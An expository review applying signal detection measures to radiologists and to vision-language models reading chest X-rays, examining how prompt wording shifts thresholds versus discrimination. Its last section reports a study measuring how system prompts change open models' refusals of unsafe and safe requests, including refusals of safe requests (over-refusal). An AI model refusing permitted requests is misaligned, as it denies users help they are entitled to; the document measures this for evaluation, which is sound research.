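These experiments compare a question that names the finding with one that doesn't. "Is pneumonia present?" and "Is pneumonia absent?" both name it, so any effect of naming alone should be the same for both. None of the radiologists answered a reversed question like "Is pneumonia absent?". The closest human evidence on reversed questions is still Mill and O'Connor's work on memory tests that ask "old?" or "new?".

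### When readers expect more disease

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice. Fifteen of the images were abnormal. Before each reading, the researchers told the radiologists how many abnormal images to expect, and the number was sometimes false. One group was told 9 for one reading and 15 for the other, a second was told 15 and 22, and a third was told 15 for one reading and given no number for the other. ROC analysis showed no significant effect of these expectations, but eye-tracking showed that readers looked longer and at more places when they expected more abnormal images.

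The ROC curve would also stay the same if the announcement had moved only the threshold. Reed, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?*, used the same design and reported each group's average hit and false-alarm rates. The d' and c values below are rough because they are calculated from those averages with the equal-variance formulas.

| Group | Number announced | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
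|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 readers) | 9 of 30 | 87% | 18% | 2.04 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 15 of 30 | 92% | 27% | 2.02 | −0.40 |
| 2 (7 readers) | 15 of 30 | 93% | 47% | 1.55 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 22 of 30 | 93% | 55% | 1.35 | −0.80 |
| 3 (8 readers) | 15 of 30 | 94% | 36% | 1.91 | −0.60 |
| 3 | none | 95% | 41% | 1.87 | −0.71 |

Group 1 looks like a clear case of a moved threshold, because its readers reported more when they expected more and their d' hardly changed. Their confidence ratings for normal images also rose significantly. But the shift was little more than one extra false alarm per reader (from 2.7 to 4 among the 15 normal images), and the other two groups moved less. Even when all three groups had been told the same number, 15, their c ranged from −0.40 to −0.70, so differences between the groups mattered about as much as what the researchers had told them.

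The same caution applies to the viewing times. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, a reanalysis of both experiments, reports an average of 8–10 seconds for a normal image at the lowest announced prevalence and 17–18 seconds at the highest. Most of that difference is between groups. In the 2014 data, the average rose from about 8.5 to 11.8 seconds in group 1 and from about 17.0 to 18.3 seconds in group 2.

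Radiologists in a clinic get a patient history rather than an expected prevalence. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, had 33 radiologists read the same 47 chest films, 10 of which contained a nodule. The researchers either told them the films came from people with previous cancer, told them the films came from visa applicants, or gave no history. Each radiologist read the films under two of these three conditions.

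Among the ten who read under both the cancer and the visa labels, median specificity was 54% with the cancer label and 70% with the visa label (P = .02). The share of nodules they located was 70% with the cancer label and 65% with the visa label, and an ROC-type score that also requires the right location was 0.70 and 0.76. Littlefair and colleagues found neither difference significant. The false-alarm rate was therefore higher with the cancer label, but discrimination did not change detectably. A lower threshold should also have raised the hit rate, but with ten nodules per reader, one nodule changes that rate by ten points, so a modest rise would be hard to detect. Neither label differed significantly from no history.

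### When the disease really is rarer

Actual prevalence is harder to study, because changing it means changing the set of cases. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, reviewed 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that had varied prevalence. In one, from 1996, Egglin and Feinstein had six radiologists look for blood clots in 24 lung angiograms, in a context where either 20% or 60% of cases were positive. Sensitivity rose from 60% in the low-prevalence context to 75% in the high-prevalence one, an effect Egglin and Feinstein called context bias. But higher sensitivity alone could come from either a lower threshold or better discrimination.

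The other two studies share one dataset. In 2003 David Gur and colleagues had 14 readers judge chest images at five levels of prevalence, from 2% to 28%, and could detect no difference in the area under the ROC curve. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) then examined the readers' confidence ratings. The rarer an abnormality was, the more confident the readers tended to be that it was present, and the increase was about the same for images with and without it. When both distributions of ratings shift up by the same amount, they overlap as much as before, so the area stays the same. But more images of both kinds then count as positive at any fixed cut-off, so the operating point moves.

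Radiologists in one study unexpectedly became more willing to see a disease as it became rarer, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the reverse in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a screening service, where cancer is rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also reports fewer false alarms at low prevalence, as a stricter threshold would produce.

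But the clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found that radiologists read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory. A study of 27 radiologists in Boone's review likewise found that sensitivity and specificity were both higher in routine practice, which a change in threshold alone cannot produce. If the setting itself affects discrimination, prevalence may not explain the whole gap between 30% and 12%.

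### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, offer a possible explanation for the conflicting directions. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often signal leukemia. Lyu and colleagues showed people pictures of single cells for two seconds each and asked whether each was a blast. They analyzed data from 25 novices, who had a short training session, and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. Each person judged 360 pictures with feedback after every answer and 360 without. In each set of 360, half of the first 120 pictures showed blasts, but only a fifth of the remaining 240 did, and participants weren't told about the change.

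With feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rare. The fitted averages imply that the criterion c rose from about 0 to 0.55 in novices and from about 0 to 0.27 in professionals. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. Prevalence had no effect on d' in most comparisons, but the professionals who began without feedback discriminated better once blasts became rare (P = .013), which Lyu and colleagues cannot fully explain. Professionals had a much higher d' overall, by about 0.9, and their skill reduced the effect of prevalence on their criterion without removing it.

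Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance their two kinds of error. When blasts become rare, feedback shows people that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they report fewer blasts. People who get no feedback and don't know the base rate can't make this correction, and may even start to report more. In earlier experiments with dots on a scale from blue to purple, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. The same kind of shift might have happened to Gur's readers. The clinic readers in the mammography study, by contrast, already knew that cancer is rare in screening. Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were rare, experts were stricter and novices were more lenient.

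A shift in c doesn't show how the shift happened. In an earlier experiment with blast cells, Trueblood and colleagues told participants how common the cells were, and c shifted in much the same way for novices and experts. They also fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches one answer or the other. In that model, novices mostly started closer to the answer they expected to be common, while experts also changed how they weighed the picture.

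### Do radiologists differ in threshold or in skill?

When two radiologists disagree about the same patients, one may be more accurate than the other or may only apply a stricter threshold. Carl D'Orsi and John Swets interpreted the variation among mammographers as largely a difference in thresholds. The National Academies report *Saving Women's Lives* (2005) lists several reasons thresholds might differ, including the patient's risk, her symptoms, and the chance of a lawsuit over a missed cancer. The findings of *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* also fit this view, since more experienced radiologists seem to have been stricter rather than more accurate. They had lower sensitivity and higher specificity, but experience showed no association with accuracy after adjustment for variables that affect the threshold.

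Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, dispute that this explains most disagreement, at least for pneumonia. They analyzed more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows.

If all radiologists were equally skilled, saw comparable patients and differed only in threshold, they would sit on one ROC curve, and those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss less of it. But in the data Chan describes in *Selection with Skills*, radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also have higher *false omission rates*, the share of patients they clear who do have pneumonia. A single ROC curve can't produce that pattern, so the radiologists must differ in skill.

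But why would the less-skilled radiologists diagnose *more*? Chan and colleagues' answer is that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm, and that those who see less clearly protect themselves by lowering the threshold. The equal-variance model shows how this works. At a position x on the evidence line, measured from the midpoint, the with-finding curve is exp(d'x) times as high as the without-finding curve. A reader who wants to minimize the total cost of errors should report the finding when that ratio exceeds

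β = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

which puts the threshold at c = ln(β) / d'. When misses are costly enough to make β less than 1, c is negative, and it becomes more negative as d' shrinks.

Take 1,000 patients of whom 100 have pneumonia, and let a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, so that β is 0.45. (These figures are invented.)

| | More skilled | Less skilled |
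|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Best c | −0.32 | −0.53 |
| Patients diagnosed | 253 | 462 |
| Pneumonias missed | 6 | 10 |
| False omission rate | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The less-skilled reader diagnoses far more patients and still misses more pneumonia. If the more skilled reader lowered their threshold until they also diagnosed 462 patients, they would miss only about one case. An evaluator who saw only the diagnosis rates would think the less-skilled reader diagnoses pneumonia too readily and ask for a stricter threshold, which would make that reader miss even more cases. This is why Chan and colleagues find that policies to improve skill do better than uniform guidelines. They estimate that variation in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

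That figure leaves much that D'Orsi and Swets's explanation could account for. It concerns pneumonia rather than mammograms, and it depends on a fitted model and on each radiologist seeing a comparable mix of patients. I don't expect the balance between the two explanations to be the same in every specialty, and they are compatible if weak discrimination itself leads people to choose a low threshold. Years of practice can also be a poor guide to skill. Among the six examiners in Pillong and colleagues' salivary gland study, the one with the highest d' had six years of experience, while two others had more than 20.

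### What carries over to models

The same arithmetic applies to AI models, and their threshold and discrimination can also change together. A wording that makes a model worse at telling positive cases from negative ones might also raise or lower its threshold for reporting a finding, and correcting the threshold would then fix only part of the problem.

A prompt can also suggest prevalence, with phrases such as "this patient has had cancer" or "these are screening images", and a model could respond to them as Littlefair's radiologists did. An evaluator who compares a presence question with an absence question therefore has to keep every such hint identical in both prompts. The findings on feedback apply only if the model receives feedback. A model that answers each question in a fresh session doesn't learn that most of its earlier errors were false alarms.

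Swensson's first stage is harder to apply to models. A radiologist decides where to look and when to stop, and Reed's readers looked longer when they expected more disease. An instruction can therefore change what evidence a person collects before they apply a threshold to it. A model receives the whole image at once. The question may still affect which parts of the image influence its answer, but this may not work like a radiologist's search. A question that points to one spot also may not reduce a model's performance as much as it reduced that of Swensson's readers.

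People's judgments also change over a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reanalyzed three large experiments and found that readers' average score for abnormal cases fell as the session went on. In the blast-cell study, novices who had just finished the feedback block kept their strict threshold in the next block, with a c of 0.89, even though half the cells were blasts again. Researchers have to balance the order of conditions to keep such drift out of a comparison. Using separate sessions removes it for a model, but a long conversation about many images could cause a similar drift.

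The usual reason for making human readers wait weeks between two readings of the same film is that they might remember it, but there is little evidence to support this concern. Boone and colleagues found one study that had tested it directly, in which eight radiologists reread mammograms they had interpreted in the clinic. They did no better on those than on unfamiliar ones, and seven of the eight did not remember having seen any of them.

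## Do models that read medical images move their threshold when the question changes?

Rewording a prompt can change how often a model reports a finding far more than any instruction did for the radiologists. It is harder to say whether the threshold moved, because many researchers report only accuracy or sensitivity, and some of the largest changes come from models that can hardly tell cases with the finding from cases without it under any wording.

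### From no findings to every finding

In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on chest X-rays from two American collections and one Spanish one. They asked about six findings, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung), using two prompts. The narrative prompt told the model to state whether each finding was present or absent, and a program extracted the verdicts from the model's response. The binary prompt asked for a single "yes" or "no" about one finding at a time.

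LLaVA-Med, a small biomedical model, reported no findings in 60,070 narrative judgments, but with the binary prompt it reported every finding on every film. These results are at opposite ends of the ROC curve, which a model can reach at any level of discrimination, so the yes-no margin is more informative. The margin's AUC on the Spanish films was 0.468, no better than chance.

So, at least with the binary prompt, this model had no usable evidence to apply a threshold to, and its accuracy depended only on how common each finding was.

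Yu and colleagues do not attribute this to the model alone. They used only one prompt of each kind, and their program marked all six findings as absent whenever a report described the film as normal. They also did not record which tokens stood for "yes" and "no" in the binary runs, so they call those results exploratory.

CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, is a better candidate for a real threshold effect. On the Spanish films, its narrative answers missed every case of five findings and 89% of the cases of the sixth, an enlarged heart. With the binary prompt, its yes-no margin had an AUC of 0.692 on the same films, equivalent to a d' of about 0.7, and was above chance for all six findings. The model could therefore get some evidence from these films, and a very strict threshold would explain why its narrative answers missed so many cases. This explanation is uncertain because the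 missed cases and the AUC come from different prompts, and the model may use the image differently under each.

Google's MedGemma also produced no findings in its 21,862 narrative judgments of the Spanish X-rays, but it did produce findings on them when given the binary prompt. Yu and colleagues have no AUC for MedGemma on those X-rays.

The shift is much less visible in agreement and accuracy. Across all the collections, MedGemma gave the same verdict under both prompts 89.7% of the time, mostly because both verdicts were "absent". Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.20. CheXagent gave the same verdict 85.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. With the binary prompt, accuracy was 3.0 points lower for MedGemma and 11.4 points lower for CheXagent. A lower threshold, worse discrimination or both could explain these drops.

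In 2024, Li and Chong reported an early example of such a swing in *Prompt-Induced Bias in Vision Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 chest X-rays of young children, half of them with pneumonia. The model detected 18% of the pneumonia cases with a neutral prompt and 99% with one that suggested the answer, while its AUC stayed between 0.35 and 0.53 across the four prompts. The prompts moved the model roughly along the ROC diagonal, where the true and false positive rates are equal.

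### "Normal?" and "abnormal?"

None of the radiologists in the older experiments answered a reversed question, but four small open models have. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) showed the models 50 chest films with pneumonia and 50 labeled as having no finding. They worded the question in six ways, including "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?". Answers to these two questions can be recoded as answers about pneumonia, because the films without pneumonia had no other labeled finding.

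The paper gives the number of right and wrong answers under each wording, along with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

When a model answers every question, these figures are enough to calculate its hit and false-alarm rates. For example, 44 errors and an F1 of 0.21 imply 6 hits among the 50 pneumonia cases. The 44 missed cases account for all the errors, so there were no false alarms. The table applies this calculation to the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. Pneumonia is the positive class under every wording, and d' and c include the usual correction for rates of 0.

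| Wording | Correct | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 | 12% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 75 | 50% | 0% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? (one refusal) | 72 | 45% | 0% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 76 | 54% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Is this image normal? | 70 | 66% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
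| Is this image abnormal? | 68 | 62% | 26% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The last two rows are the closest these studies come to asking about both presence and absence on the same films. Reversing the question did not noticeably change MedGemma's threshold or its discrimination, but with only 50 films of each kind, a shift of a few tenths in either measure could easily go unnoticed.

LLaVA, a general-purpose model, did react to the reversal. It called 45 of the 100 films abnormal when the question was "normal?" and only 4 when the question was "abnormal?". The earlier formulas give it a threshold of about 0.9 and a preference for "no" of about 0.8. But it reported abnormality almost as often on healthy films as on films with pneumonia (40% against 50% when asked "normal?", and 4% of both when asked "abnormal?"), so its "threshold" depended very little on what the films showed.

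McLaughlin and colleagues highlight the first two rows, where swapping the order of the options took MedGemma from 56 correct answers to 75. The d' values suggest that discrimination nearly doubled, but d' is unreliable when there are no false alarms, and neither wording produced any. The data would also fit a model with a d' of 2 under both wordings and only its threshold changing. To get hit rates of 12% and 50%, that model would need false-alarm rates of about 0.1% and 2%, and it would still have roughly a 30% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 healthy films under either wording.

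The whole change could therefore be in how readily the model chose "pneumonia". A bias toward option B would explain it, and LLaVA seems to have one. It chose option B for every film when that option was "no pneumonia", and for about two thirds of them when it was "pneumonia".

Discrimination more plausibly differs between the wordings that name pneumonia and those that ask about normality. MedGemma was stricter when the question named pneumonia, and in three of those four rows its d' was about twice as high. Berbaum and colleagues similarly found that radiologists detected abnormalities better when a prompt named the right category. Still, each d' here is uncertain by about half a unit or more. "Abnormal" also covers more than pneumonia, so MedGemma may have been reacting to something else in the healthy films.

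Refusals further complicate the analysis. Gemma, the general-purpose model that MedGemma is built on, always answered "Is this image normal?" but refused 84 times out of 100 when asked whether the image contained pneumonia. It was right on 15 of the 16 films it did answer. A yes-or-no ROC curve can't represent refusals, and a d' calculated from those 16 films would describe only the small subset left by the model's refusals.

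LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% under all six wordings. Its F1 scores show that it gave every film the same verdict under each wording, which fits what Yu and colleagues saw.

### A second template without the radiologist's report

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, tested whether MedGemma-27B still uses a chest X-ray when the prompt includes the radiologist's written report. To check their results, they changed "Does this chest X-ray show edema?" to "Is edema present on this chest X-ray?", and reworded the questions about other findings the same way, on 3,199 cases. With the report in the prompt, balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) was 0.908 for both wordings. Without the report, the new wording raised balanced accuracy from 0.479 to 0.621 and the correct-rejection rate from 0.06 to 0.29.

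The hit rate is twice the balanced accuracy minus the specificity, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| Without the report | "Does this X-ray show...?" | "Is ... present?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 94% | 71% |
| d' | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| c | −1.4 | −1.1 |

Hits went up and false alarms went down, which shifting a single threshold cannot do. This doesn't establish that a trivial rewording made the model better at reading films, because the two rates come from different questions. In this part of the study, the 2,707 cases with a finding each got a question about that finding, while the 492 cases without one got a question about "any acute cardiopulmonary finding". The new template may have made the model slightly more likely to report specific findings and much less likely to report "any finding", with no change in how well it reads films. The paper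 reports enough to calculate d' and c, but they don't have their usual meaning here because the cases didn't all receive the same question.

In the main experiment, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues asked all 14 questions about every case, using only one template. The word in the blank made a large difference. Without the report, the model classified every film as showing atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). For pneumonia, its hit rate was 75% and its false-alarm rate was 67%, giving a c of about −0.6. For fractures, the rates were 28% and 11%, giving a c of about +0.9.

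These values are relative to the evidence for each finding, but they show that a single threshold would be a poor summary of a whole model. When the researchers removed the image as well as the report, the model answered "yes" to every question. This could reflect a very low threshold or a preference for the word "yes", and the data can't show which without a reversed question.

Answer order mattered much less here than it did for McLaughlin's models. Changing the instruction from "Answer with exactly Yes or No" to "Answer with exactly No or Yes" changed fewer than 2% of the answers. Either the model's larger size or the lack of letters on the options could explain the difference.

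### Prompts about tubes and catheters

The newest commercial models in this group of studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which are noticeably weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested them alongside GPT-4o on 4,813 chest X-rays. The models had to find breathing tubes, feeding tubes and two kinds of catheter. They also had to judge whether each device was in a safe position, except for one kind of catheter.

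Güzel and colleagues compared three prompts on 103 of the films. One gave detailed rules, another added an instruction to reason through each device first, and the last was a short paragraph with no rules. GPT-4o found 32% of the breathing tubes with the short prompt and 80% with the reasoning prompt. It found between 24% and 85% of the feeding tubes, depending on the prompt. The other models varied less. Claude found between 54% and 73% of the feeding tubes, and Gemini found between 47% and 59%.

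The article discusses these swings in terms of sensitivity and leaves each prompt's specificity to a supplement, but interpreting a swing requires both. Suppose GPT-4o's false-alarm rate for feeding tubes had gone from 10% to 70% as its hit rate went from 24% to 85%. Its d' would have gone from about 0.6 to 0.5, and nearly all of the apparent improvement would have come from a lower threshold. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, nearly all of the improvement would have come from better discrimination.

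The difference between devices is evidence against a general readiness to report them. With the short prompt, GPT-4o had its worst result for breathing tubes, but its detection of Swan–Ganz catheters, which run through the heart, rose from 40% to 60%. Gemini's detection of those catheters rose from 20% to 70%. If only thresholds moved, they must have moved in different directions for different devices.

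Random variation was large, but it is unlikely to explain the swings. When GPT-4o read the same films three times with the same prompt, the average kappa between runs was 0.20 for feeding tubes and 0.30 for breathing tubes. This noise changes many individual answers and lowers d', but the changes should mostly cancel out in a rate.

Claude's prompt contained an extra rule to call a device's position abnormal when uncertain, which amounts to a direct request for a lower threshold. Claude still missed all 48 of the misplaced breathing and feeding tubes and 98% of the misplaced central lines. Without a run that left the rule out, we can't tell whether it had any effect, but it clearly didn't move the threshold to a useful level. Moving the threshold further might not have helped, since all three models had a balanced accuracy between 0.41 and 0.53 at judging position.

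The study also shows that the choice of films can produce what looks like a change of threshold. In the main set, all three models reported central lines on most films that had none, with specificities of 9% to 28%, but on a set of Spanish films their specificities were 64% to 70%. The models may have mistaken other devices for central lines, since all but three of the 106 films without a central line in the main set showed some other device. Güzel and colleagues instead attribute the low specificities to the fact that 98% of the films in the main set contained a central line. That can't be the direct cause, because specificity depends only on the films without one, and a model judging one film at a time has no information about how common central lines are in the set.

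Two of the authors, both radiologists, also read 377 of the films without knowing the labels or the models' answers. They scored higher than the models in all 42 comparisons, and 33 of the differences were statistically significant. For breathing tubes, both had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, against 0.84 for Gemini, the best model. Gemini's c for breathing tubes on the full set was close to zero (about −0.1), so a badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain that gap. The radiologists filled in the same form for every film, so we can't tell from their readings whether a different prompt would have shifted their thresholds too.

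### Nodules that the report leaves out

A model that writes a general report can leave out a finding without denying it. In *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University had six models write such reports on 247 films, 154 of which had a single lung nodule. According to AuntMinnie's trade article *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, they asked five models for a "concise report" without mentioning nodules and gave the sixth no text. Two radiologists then decided whether each report described a nodule.

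The d' and c values here come from the published rates, again with the correction for zeros.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 0% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8% | 11.8% | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 5.2% | 0% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% | −0.7 | 2.0 |

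LLaVA-Rad found the most nodules, and AuntMinnie names it the best performer for that reason. But LLaVA-Rad described nodules slightly more often on films without them than on films with them, so its lead comes entirely from a lower threshold. Only RadVLM and MedGemma showed any sign of telling the two kinds of film apart, based on just 17 and 8 detected nodules. All six models were right on 36% to 45% of the films, while a program that reported a nodule every time would be right on 62%.

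High values of c are unsurprising when the prompt doesn't ask about nodules. Swensson's radiologists also reported fewer nodules, and far fewer lookalikes, when they were searching for abnormalities in general. Each model received only one prompt, so we don't know how it would respond to "Is there a nodule?", and Nishio and colleagues suggest testing more specific prompts. MedGemma would be a good candidate because it reported findings when given Yu and colleagues' binary prompt on films where its narrative answers had reported none.

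*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* likewise found high specificity and low sensitivity in GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 films. That combination means the models rarely reported a pneumothorax, but it doesn't show whether they had better evidence they could have used.

### Options that begin with "No"

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that counts polarity errors directly. Its main part consists of multiple-choice questions about films that show a certain finding. For a film with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the question would be "Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?", and the options might be "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis".

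On 235 such questions, the small MedGemma was right 31.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 30.2%, about what guessing would give. But each model wrongly chose the negated option 153 times, and MedGemma gave only 8 other wrong answers and Qwen only 11, so they weren't guessing. They scored similarly, 33.1% and 30.5%, on 135,754 questions made from a much larger set of films. Other models did better. GPT-4o scored 62.6% and chose the negated option 25 times, and LLaVA-Med never chose it.

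Fang and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the answers. If a question was about what is present and the model had picked the only negated option, a program replaced it with the positive option for the same finding. This raised MedGemma to 96.6% and Qwen to 95.3% without retraining. The models seem to have recognized the finding but attached a "no" to it.

#### A polarity error or a missed finding?

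A more ordinary reason to choose "No consolidation" is that the model didn't find enough evidence of consolidation. A strict threshold would then produce the same answer as a polarity error.

The test can't easily separate these, because every film in this part has the finding. Like Wixted's imaginary memory test, it gives no false-alarm rate, so d' and c can't be calculated. The repair rule benefits from this because the right answer to every question is the option whose negation is also offered. A program could score 100% without opening the image. On films without consolidation, the same rule would turn correct denials into false alarms.

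A control experiment suggests that many of the negated answers came from models failing to recognize the finding. For 210 of the questions, Fang and colleagues replaced the negated option with another finding that was absent from the film. If the models had recognized the finding and been confused only by the "no", they should have scored about as well as they did after the repair. Instead, MedGemma rose from 30% to only 57% and Qwen from 30% to 46%, while GPT-4o fell from 62% to 46%. The control was somewhat harder because it had two wrong findings to rule out instead of one, but that alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 40 or 50 points.

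Results from *chain-of-thought* prompting, which has a model reason step by step before it answers, suggest the same thing. This prompting cut Qwen's negated answers from 153 to 57, but of the 96 answers that were no longer negated, only 57 became correct and the other 39 were wrong in some other way. MedGemma's negated answers fell less, from 153 to 122.

The rates also differed greatly between findings, as they would if the model had a separate threshold for each. MedGemma chose the negated option for every film with consolidation or pneumothorax but for only 11% of those with atelectasis. The larger MedGemma in the study by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also reported atelectasis very readily and was fairly strict about pneumothorax, but it was not strict about consolidation.

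Thresholds can't explain all of this, however. When Fang and colleagues reworded the negated option, MedGemma chose "No evidence of X" on 215 of the 235 films but "X is not present" on only 124. The films and the question were the same, which suggests some preference for particular phrases. The failure is also much less common in ordinary test questions. On a 5,000-question sample from ReXVQA, a general chest X-ray test, MedGemma answered 82.4% correctly and contradicted the question in this way only 17 times, although it answered just 43.1% of the questions involving negation correctly.

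LLaVA-Med had the highest accuracy of any model on the 235 questions, 74%, but this score may not reflect how well it reads images. The correct option was always in the same position, so a model that tended to choose that position would score well. In two other studies, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer for every film.

#### Questions about what is absent

The second part of CXR-ContraBench pairs films that lack a finding with the question "Which of the following findings is absent?". For a film without pneumothorax, "Pneumothorax" counts as correct and "No pneumothorax" counts as a contradiction, even though the latter is true of the film. Qwen chose the negated option on 504 of 507 questions (0.4% accuracy), and GPT-4o chose it on 470 (2.2% accuracy).

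GPT-4o chose the negated option for 11% of the films with the finding and 93% of those without it, so these results don't show that it can't handle absence. A model would produce this pattern if it treated "No pneumothorax" as a statement about the film and could judge fairly well whether it was true. The word "absent" in the question might also have made GPT-4o more likely to choose the "No" option. Because the question and the films changed together, the data can't separate these explanations.

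Prompts had inconsistent effects on these questions:

| Model and change | Negated answers before | Negated answers after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, chain-of-thought | 42 | 446 |
| MedGemma-4B, chain-of-thought | 351 | 282 |
| MedGemma-4B, added instruction about polarity | 351 | 406 |
| MedGemma-27B, added instruction about polarity | 335 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, added instruction about polarity | 470 | 135 |
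| MedGemma-4B, options in shuffled order | 351 | 256 |

Shuffling helped, so position also played a part. Fang and colleagues also trained the small MedGemma and Qwen on 4,000 questions in the same format, and both then scored 100% on both parts of the test. They caution that the models may have learned only to avoid options that start with "No".

### Which studies report enough

The six main studies differ in how much they reveal about threshold and discrimination.

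| Study | Wordings compared | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Narrative and binary prompts | Agreement and change in accuracy; AUC for the binary prompt only |
| McLaughlin and colleagues | Six, including "normal?" and "abnormal?" | d' and c wherever the model refused little or nothing |
| Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues | Two templates | d' and c, but from different questions for cases with and without a finding |
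| Güzel and colleagues | Three prompts | Hit rates in the article; specificity is in a supplement |
| Nishio and colleagues | None | d' and c for a single prompt |
| Fang and colleagues | Several forms of question and option | Accuracy and choices of the negated option; no false-alarm rate |

Only McLaughlin and colleagues report the figures needed to compare d' and c between a question and its opposite, and those figures cover 100 films and models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. None of the six studies reports the yes-no margin for the same films under both a presence question and an absence question.

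## Does the same happen when models judge text?

Text is easier to study than X-rays in one respect, because researchers can run thousands of items with known answers under dozens of prompts. In these studies, instructions and hints mostly move the threshold. But a prompt that tells a model what to look for, or that contains a negation, can also change how well the model tells cases apart.

### Refusing unsafe requests

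Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and counted a refusal as a judgment that the request was unsafe. They wrote eight families of prompts. For example, one told the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse unsafe requests, and another to ask when the user's intent was unclear. Each family had three levels of detail (vague, explicit, and explicit with a rule for uncertain cases), with three versions at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every prompt.

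Prompt family had a *partial eta squared* of .286 for the threshold, c, and .080 for discrimination, d'. This statistic measures how much of the variation a factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain:

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The values for different factors therefore don't add up to 1. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with a value of .942 for c and .914 for d'.

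The gap between .286 and .080 arises partly because d' is measured with more random error than c. Since c is half the sum of two z-scores and d' is their full difference, the same random error in the hit and false-alarm rates gives d' twice the standard error of c. The extra error counts as unexplained variation and lowers the statistic for d'.

In the raw values, wording still has a larger effect on the threshold, c, than on d'. Average c was 0.55 under the "answer" prompts and 0.30 under the "refuse" prompts, and it was lower under "refuse" in all 13 models. At a d' of 2.4, about the average, that change would raise refusals from 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. The largest difference in d' that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is between 2.46 for "answer" prompts and 2.25 for prompts about having enough evidence. That difference shifts the z-score of each refusal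 rate by only about 0.1, while the change in c shifts it by 0.25. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, without significantly changing d'.

The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were unsafe, so each of those eight changes a model's hit rate by 12.5 points. The frontier models' d' values, from 2.9 to 4.1, are therefore rough. The main result holds with only the ten open models, for which partial eta squared is .360 for c and .063 for d'.

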